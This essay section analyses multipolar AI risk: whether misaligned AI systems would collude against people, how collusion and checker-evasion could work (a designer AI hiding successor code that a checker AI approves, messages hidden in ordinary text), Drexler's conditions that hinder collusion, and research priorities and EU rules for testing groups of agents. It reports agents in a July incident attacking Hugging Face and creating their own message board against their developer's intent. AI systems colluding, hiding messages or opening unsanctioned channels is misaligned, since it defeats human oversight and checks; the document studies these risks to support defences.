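Systems with different goals might still work together against people. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They could examine one another's code to work out which of them would keep a promise, which people could not do.

In one of his examples, people ask one AI to design tiny machines and another to check the design for danger. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. People hope that this difference will keep the checker honest. But the designer could hide code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker would see the code and approve the design, and people wouldn't know the code was there.

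Thane Ruthenis makes a less technical argument in *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying*. He imagines a tribe that meets explorers from two industrial countries. The countries hate each other, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. But the two countries' representatives meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. They learn what the tribe is planning, make each other better offers and divide its land between them.

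On this view, the powerful parties only need to communicate faster and better with one another than with the weak, and they don't need to be loyal to one another. AI systems could exchange thousands of proposals while a human committee read the first one. They might also hide messages in ordinary text. If the systems agreed to build a joint successor, people could add their own goals to it only if they knew how to put human values into an AI system, or how to check that someone else had done so.

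But small states sometimes gain by playing large ones against each other, and some of the AI systems might not be misaligned. A reader replying to Ruthenis in *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* expects AI systems that partly share human values to form a coalition around those values. Misaligned systems, which would have little in common, might then form a rival coalition. If so, people would need enough partly aligned systems to win, which again raises the question of how many are enough.

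Drexler thinks people can prevent collusion by choosing how the systems work together. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a section of his 2019 report, he lists conditions that help or hinder it:

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plot that can succeed even if some refuse | A plot that one refusal can ruin |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
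| Free communication | A few limited channels |
| Repeated dealings in which each sees what the others did | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
| Shared knowledge of the whole situation | Systems that know little about one another's situation |

A government that used AI systems to propose and criticise plans for protecting its water supply could send a plan back if any one critic objected. It could also keep the systems from remembering earlier projects or contacting one another freely. Drexler argues that organisations would want most of these features anyway, since competing proposals and varied critics also produce better answers.

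Adding more AI systems makes a plot among them harder to keep secret, but less so if the systems are similar. Suppose a plot fails if any system reports it, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so. With twenty systems, the plot has a 36% chance of staying secret. With a hundred, it has a 0.6% chance. But if all the systems run on the same model and always make the same choice, the chance of secrecy is 95% however many there are. Correlation therefore raises the risk of collusion as well as the risk of shared mistakes.

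People could also reward systems for reporting plots. If twenty systems plan to divide the world equally, each expects 5% of it if they succeed. A system that sees a 38% chance that the other nineteen all keep quiet should value the plot at just under 2% of the world. It would do better to report the plot for any reward larger than that. But even 2% of the world is an enormous reward, and the system would have to believe that people would give it. Ruthenis compares offering a small reward to offering an AI two extra paperclips while it negotiates over the galaxy.

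The July break-in at Hugging Face is weak evidence against his proposal, because it met most of the conditions for easy collusion: similar agents, a shared message board and a plot that could continue despite some refusals. But the agents set up that board even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, so a developer that relies on limiting the channels between agents has to find every channel before they do.

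Yudkowsky would not expect limits on communication to stop AI systems from coordinating, because he thinks sufficiently advanced systems could do so by predicting one another, without sending any messages. Drexler's defence depends partly on denying each system the information it would need to make those predictions. They disagree about whether a system can be capable enough to solve a hard problem and still fail to work out who is checking its answer. Results from today's models cannot settle this, because these models may be much worse at such predictions than a superintelligence would be.

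Drexler's argument is also narrower than the case for a balance of power. He is writing mainly about systems that answer questions inside an organisation that controls what they see. Rival companies' agents in an open economy can talk freely, deal with one another for years and watch what the others do. His argument supports using several untrusted systems to check one another's work, but it gives much less reason to expect that rival systems in an open economy would each protect people from the others.

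### War and races between developers

Rival systems that do not collude may fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war between AI systems could kill people even if neither side was trying to harm them, much as human wars kill civilians. They think a world with many systems is safer only if such conflicts are rare enough. If the conflicts are not rare enough, it might be better to have one dominant system and accept the single large risk that it is misaligned.

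Suppose a dominant system has a 50% chance of being aligned, and people are permanently safe if it is. A world of rival systems avoids that risk but has a 1% chance each year of a war that kills everyone. The chance of survival then falls to the same 50% after about 69 years and keeps falling. If the yearly chance of war is 0.1%, this takes about 690 years. Rivalry could therefore be a good temporary arrangement if it gives people time to make a lasting peace or learn how to align AI reliably.

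Rivalry between developers can also make each system less likely to be aligned. A developer that expects a competitor to overtake it may shorten its safety tests or refuse to pause just before its AI becomes superintelligent, when a pause might be most useful.

Suppose a developer working without competition has a 60% chance of aligning its system, and a race among four developers lowers each one's chance to 40%. If one aligned system is enough and the results are independent, the race still raises the chance of safety to 87%. Competition would have to cut each developer's chance to about 20% to cancel the benefit of having four systems. If all four systems must be aligned, however, the chance of safety falls to less than 3%. The effect of a race therefore depends, again, on whether attack or defence is easier.

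### One Western project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading Western developers into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes the effects of such a merger as very uncertain, but tentatively concludes that it would probably be harmful because it would concentrate too much power.

A merger would end most racing among Western companies, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. But governments could reduce racing without a merger by requiring every company to meet the same safety rules. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have a reason to search for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and customers may prefer a safer product if they can tell which one is safer.

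The effect of a single American project on the race with China is harder to predict. By pooling its companies' chips, the United States might get far enough ahead to be able to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's chips. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, it might find it politically difficult to slow down even with a long lead.

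It is also unclear whether one project would be more secure than several. One project would have fewer separate systems to protect and probably more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target. With several projects, a thief who wants a powerful model needs to steal from only one of them. If a single project has a 30% chance of having its model stolen, three independent projects would each have to keep the chance below about 11% for the overall risk to be lower. They might manage this if the government gave all three the same protection it would have given one, or if attackers had to divide their efforts among them.

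Forethought worries most about what the leaders of a single project could do. With no Western competitors, they would not need to sell their best systems to stay in business, so they could keep them for themselves. They could also more easily give an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, because fewer outside experts could detect it. The project would probably work so closely with the US government that neither could act as an independent check on the other.

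A well-designed project could avoid some of this. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But such rules last only as long as the people in power keep them, whereas a company in a competitive market must keep selling good products to survive.

The case for merging AI projects is strongest if one misaligned or stolen system could cause a catastrophe that no other system could prevent. Each extra project would then add another chance of disaster. Merging looks much worse if people can defend against AI and the main danger is that a small group will use it to seize power. Since nobody knows which situation we are in, Forethought would rather improve both options than push for either. Stronger security would help in both cases.

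The number of projects can also differ from the number of distinct AI systems. A single project could build several systems with different designs and use them to check one another. Five companies could also adapt the same model and produce nearly identical systems. If Western projects merged and China kept its own, the world would still have at least two leading projects.

### Who would hold power

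Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence could become powerful enough to be something like a world government, even if nobody had planned this. Having several powerful systems makes it harder for the people in charge of one project to take permanent control.

Even well-meaning rulers could waste much of the future if there were very few of them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many people should share power, leaving aside fairness and the fact that people who seize power are often unusually bad. It assumes that some moral views are better than others, that the best one would always value more resources, and that people could trade after an intelligence explosion.

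In one of its models, most people care mainly about life in our own galaxy. A few, whom it calls "bodhisattvas" after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, want to use the rest of the universe in the best possible way. A few "rivals" want it for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. The bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies according to their numbers, so the share of possible value that people achieve is

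*B* / (*B* + *R*),

where *B* is the number of bodhisattvas and *R* is the number of rivals. If neither group has any members in power, the value is close to zero.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With a single ruler, the expected value is 0.01% of what is possible. It rises to 1% with a hundred people in power, about 43% with 10,000, and almost exactly 50% with a million. Adding people helps at first because it makes it more likely that someone in power will care about the best use of distant resources. After that, adding more hardly changes the balance between bodhisattvas and rivals.

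A larger group in power could also agree to fund things that each member values only a little. If each member values a dollar spent on a shared good as much as one cent spent on their own projects, the group needs at least a hundred members for an agreement to fund it to benefit them all. Sharing power could also improve decisions, because a dictator surrounded by flatterers and agreeable AI might never hear a good argument against a bad idea. Forethought expects that increasing the number of rulers from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred would provide most of the benefit of arguing with equals.

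But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy what others value. This matters if one person could do so alone, perhaps by starting a wasteful race to seize distant galaxies, though Forethought considers that unlikely. When the models include both the benefits and the dangers, the best number of people in power is between about 10,000 and a million. These figures depend on guesses about how rare bodhisattvas, rivals and destroyers are. Fairness and other considerations outside the models are probably reasons to share power more widely still.

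The models also assume that the people in power differ as much as people chosen at random from around the world. A hundred officials from one political party, or a hundred employees of one AI company, would be much more alike. A hundred similar rulers may provide little more moral diversity than a handful of very different ones, just as ten copies of one AI system may provide little more safety than a single copy.

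Having several AI systems does not by itself spread power widely. If ten rival systems each obey a different dictator, only ten people hold power. In the bodhisattva model, that raises the expected value only from 0.01%, with one dictator, to 0.1%. A single system that reliably carried out the decisions of a democratic world government could give billions of people a say, although everyone would depend on that system continuing to do so.

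## How to divide safety work when nobody knows whether one system will dominate

Researchers and funders have to choose projects before anyone knows whether one AI system will dominate. They can work on single systems, trying to make each one do what its principal wants, or on the ecosystem, trying to make many systems produce a good outcome together. The better choice depends on how likely dominance is, how much each kind of work would help with or without a dominant system, and how many people are already working on each.

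### The break-even probability

Let *q* be the probability that one system dominates. Suppose that one more year of a researcher's time has the following values, which are only illustrative:

| | One system dominates | Many systems remain |
|---|---|---|
| Single-system work | 3 | 1 |
| Ecosystem work | 0.5 | 2 |

Single-system work is still useful if many systems remain, because each of them has to do what somebody wants. Ecosystem work may help people in the years before one system dominates, so it is slightly useful even if that happens.

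The expected value of single-system work is 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. The expected value of ecosystem work is 0.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − 1.5*q*. Single-system work is better when

1 + 2*q* > 2 − 1.5*q*,

which means that *q* must be above 1/3.5, or about 0.29. With these values, someone who thinks dominance has only a one-in-three chance should still work on single systems.

The threshold depends on two gaps. Ecosystem work is better by 1 if many systems remain, and single-system work is better by 2.5 if one dominates, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 2.5), or about 29%. If the second gap were only 0.5, the threshold would be 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. Two people who agree that dominance has a 50% chance can therefore choose different work if they estimate the gaps differently.

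### Crowded and neglected work

The first few people in a field usually make the easiest discoveries, so a newcomer to a crowded field tends to add less. Suppose the value of one more researcher halves whenever the number already there doubles. If single-system work has *r* times as many people as ecosystem work, it is the better choice for a newcomer only when

*q* > (2*r* − 1) / (2 + 1.5*r*).

| Single-system researchers for each ecosystem researcher | Single-system work is better if *q* is above |
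|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 6 | 100% |

If the ratio is above six, a newcomer should choose ecosystem work even if one system is certain to dominate. Single-system work is worth six times as much in that case, but crowding more than cancels the advantage. This result depends on how fast returns diminish. If the value of another researcher falls only with the square root of the number already doing the same work, the threshold at a ratio of six is 69%.

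If returns diminish at the faster rate, someone who could assign every researcher would divide them in proportion to the two expected values. They would assign 39% to work on single systems if *q* is 10%, 62% if it is 50%, and 81% if it is 90%. People with very different forecasts would still want both kinds of work.

Neglect alone does not make work valuable, since a field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. A field may also be so small that a newcomer makes everyone else more productive, for example by being the only person who can check their results.

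How to divide safety work also depends on who would do it anyway. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch placed the greatest risk in side effects among many AI systems and their owners, which commercial incentives do not cover. Companies have a reason to fix an assistant that ignores its customers, because customers will not pay for it. They have less reason to prevent harm that their assistants and a competitor's jointly do to somebody else.

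### Aligning single systems first

Some people would rather do the two jobs in order. Developers would first learn to align single systems, and people would then use those systems to solve the problems of a world with many. Kosoy, for example, suggests that people leave much of the research on cooperation to aligned systems. This approach is attractive because researchers with excellent AI assistants might do in months what would now take them years.

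In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger accept part of the argument. They describe alignment as the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent AI into society, and they expect research on single/single cases (one system, one user) to help with the harder ones. But they distinguish the benefits of research from those of deployment. A breakthrough in single/single alignment allows a company to sell the system to many users, which immediately creates a multi/multi world (many systems, many users) before anyone has studied how the systems affect one another.

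They also worry that people will be falsely confident because they can safely switch off most faulty machines. A government might not dare to switch off a system that distributed the country's food.

It is uncertain whether people could catch up after deployment. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a hopeful precedent, in which countries agreed to ban CFC production just 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, diplomats would have about 17 months to reach such an agreement. As a warning, Critch and Krueger cite the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, which came from competing firms' trading programs.

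Critch and Krueger make a value judgement that people should think about multi/multi problems in technical detail before they need the solutions. They do not predict which precedent the future will resemble.

How much people need to do in advance depends on how much aligned AI would help. Suppose that preparing for a world of many systems would take 50 researchers 20 years, or 1,000 years of work in total. If aligned AI makes them ten times as productive, they will need two years. If dangerous interactions begin a year after the systems go on sale, the researchers would have to do half the work beforehand to finish in time, which would take them ten years without AI's help. But if AI makes them a hundred times as productive, they will finish in about ten weeks without starting early.

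AI can't speed up every part of the job, though. A parliament may still take years to pass a law that an AI system drafts in a minute. The plan would work better if the first developer to succeed used its system for this research before selling it, but each month of waiting would cost it revenue and give its rivals time to catch up.

Critch objected to the plan for another reason. In his 2020 survey of research areas, he called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions about collective decisions to future AI, because people would then be less able to tell whether its answers were reasonable. This is a good argument for understanding the questions but a weaker one for answering all of them in advance, since people can often check a solution they could not have found.

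He also argued that progress in alignment mainly leads companies to release powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. Whether he is right depends on how companies decide when to release. If a company waits until its system reaches a fixed level of reliability, a better alignment method lets it release sooner, but the system is no more reliable. If the method doesn't change the release date, it makes the system safer.

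Someone who agrees with Critch might think single-system work does harm if many systems remain, and value it at −0.5 instead of 1. In the first example, this would raise the threshold from 29% to 50%.

### Critch's scores in 2020

Critch gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much contributions to it would help prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. He also scored how neglected each area was, meaning how far technical progress had fallen short of what he thought people needed, and guessed what the neglect scores would be in 2030.

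| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training agents together by trial and error) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
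| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Research areas that involve more AI systems do not always score higher. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mostly to run fleets of fast machines. Even research on cooperation could teach those machines to cooperate without people. He gave interpretability 8, although it applies to a single system, and thought its most important use might be to help rival countries agree on AI treaties.

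Critch called the scores entirely subjective and assigned them without deferring to other researchers. His score of 1 for preference learning is perhaps the most surprising, because developers later used preference learning to turn language models into chat assistants. As supporters of alignment research had hoped, this made the models much better at doing what users wanted, but it also made them far easier to sell, which Critch had feared.

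### How people divide their attention now

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives the fullest recent count of people by research approach. Its estimates for six approaches that start from multiple agents add up to between 40 and 65 full-time researchers, though the true total is probably lower because several people appear under more than one approach. It estimates that over 500 work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its output. That is at least about eight times as many, so the earlier table would favour ecosystem work whatever the value of *q*.

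This comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance. The 500 include companies' post-training teams, whose work also makes products more useful. Arb Research also left out most policy work, which is a large part of ecosystem work.

The ratio depends heavily on who is counted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. Only 11 of the technical researchers belong to organisations that it classes as working on multi-agent alignment. If those 11 do all the ecosystem work, other technical researchers outnumber them by more than fifty to one. If the 500 non-technical people also count as doing ecosystem work, the two groups are nearly equal.

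Both extremes are wrong, because some policy researchers work on rules for single models and the classification puts Krueger's whole research group under another heading. These figures are too rough to give a precise threshold, but they suggest that few people were doing the technical part of ecosystem work in 2025, such as building tests for groups of agents.

Experts seem to think research on interactions between agents is promising. It consistently ranked highly in the *Expert Survey* (2025), for which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas, with each expert rating only some of them. Six of the ten most promising approaches involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. The ranking multiplied importance by tractability and didn't account for how neglected each area was, so the small number of people working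 on multi-agent problems is a further reason to join them.

Some funders are also interested. Schmidt Sciences has a research agenda with three aims, one of which includes addressing multi-agent risks.

### Work that pays in one world or both

Some kinds of work are useful whether or not one system dominates:

| Kind of work | If one system dominates | If many systems remain |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Developers can look for dangerous goals while they can still correct them | Rivals can check one another's systems before making an agreement |
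| Aligning each agent | Affects what the dominant system tries to do | Necessary, but not enough |
| Predicting what a system would do if it could seize power | Very valuable | Valuable for any system that comes close |
| Getting a system to pass its goals on accurately | Very valuable | Useful, though others can resist one system that changes |
| Agent identity | Little use once nobody can enforce rules against the system | People can find out whose agent did what |
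| Liability | Little use, for the same reason | Owners have a reason to be careful |
| Bargaining between systems | Useful mainly before one dominates | Principals can avoid wars and races that they would all lose |
| Tests of groups | Useful if the dominant system is a coordinated group | Developers can find failures that single agents do not show |

Suppose an interpretability project is worth 2.5 if one system dominates and 1.8 if many remain. Single-system work is worth more in the first case (3), and ecosystem work is worth more in the second (2). But if *q* is the probability that one system dominates, the project's expected value is 1.8 + 0.7*q*, which is higher than either alternative's when *q* is between about 9% and 62%. Someone who is very unsure whether one system will dominate can choose such a project without settling the question.

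Researchers may have to design a project differently to make it useful whether or not one system dominates. An interpretability method that requires full access to a model's weights may be fine for the model's developer but would be much less useful for a treaty between two countries, because neither would want to hand its weights to the other. Alignment training that uses only conversations with people might likewise fail to prepare an agent to negotiate with other agents.

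Liability is hard to assign when several systems cause harm together. Critch pointed out that harm is legally easier to define and punish when one party is responsible. He expected companies to reduce the harm each system causes by itself until they could legally sell it. He expected harm from interactions between systems to become a serious problem soon afterwards.

He also thought technical research could make new laws possible. Governments are reluctant to demand something that looks technically impossible, and companies can resist a rule by saying they have no way to comply. The demand is more reasonable if researchers have already published a working method. For instance, a government could hardly require developers to test groups of agents if nobody knew how to do it.

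### What laws and companies test

A safety test can examine a model, a deployment (the model with its tools, instructions and safeguards) or a group of agents. The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for AI systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

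The most demanding safety tests apply to models. Developers can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. These companies must report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put it on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP.

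A report on a model is useful because it applies to every copy, but it may come too late or leave out what matters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, ran mostly on an unreleased model, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its products.

The code also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline helps only if the company notices its own part in the breach, which OpenAI was slow to do in July.

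Even if every developer tests its own model, nobody may be responsible for testing the combination. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another publishes an algorithm that would supply it. Both groups could pass an honest test the day before the system finds the algorithm and people can no longer stop it.

Several writers have found similar gaps in the EU's rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Act alongside other laws that apply to agents, such as those on data protection and cybersecurity. In a summary of the paper, Adam Leon Smith writes that the draft technical standards only partly cover human oversight, changes in an agent's behaviour while it runs, and transparency when an action passes through several parties. For example, a traveller's agent might request a ticket from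 a booking site's agent, which might then request it from an airline's. If the traveller ends up in the wrong city, each company may be able to explain only its own step.

In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren also asks who is responsible for risks that arise between agents. One company may supply the model, another turn it into an agent, and a third deploy it.

Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the Act's stop-button requirement for treating an AI system as straightforward to stop. Effective control of agents also requires automatic records and software that detects unusual behaviour. Stopping a group of agents may be harder still. A hospital could safely stop any one of its agents, but if they all stopped at once, staff might not notice that the pharmacy had run out of insulin.

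In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg want regulators to pay more attention to the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and connects them to other systems. This would work well for a company with a team of agents, because the company controls that software. It would be harder in an open market, where agents from rival companies may not share a coordinator. It also wouldn't be enough for agents that set up their own message board, as OpenAI's did.

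The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes had been proposed the previous November, so they were not a response to the Hugging Face incident. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, says they were meant to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with existing rules.

The leading developers also have safety frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 versions of all three mainly set thresholds for dangerous abilities in a model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This approach suits dangers that a single copy could cause, but it is less suited to price-fixing or a shared attack, where the danger depends on what many copies do together.

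OpenAI's monitoring improved after July, enough that it would have given staff early warning of the attack. This monitoring protects a deployment, and it can also protect against groups of agents if it compares what many of them are doing.

| What people test | What they can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour that any copy might show | The effects of tools, instructions and safeguards |
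| A deployment | Weak safeguards and excessive permissions | What happens when it meets other companies' agents |
| A group | Collusion, conflict and work that continues after someone stops an agent | Groups that form after the test |

Developers cannot test every possible group of agents, so they could start with the groups they expect customers to use. They could run teams of ten, a hundred and a thousand copies of a model, stop one agent halfway through a job, and add agents from another company or an agent told to break a rule. If the model behaved well in teams of ten but not in teams of a thousand, the developer could still release it with a limit on how many copies may communicate.
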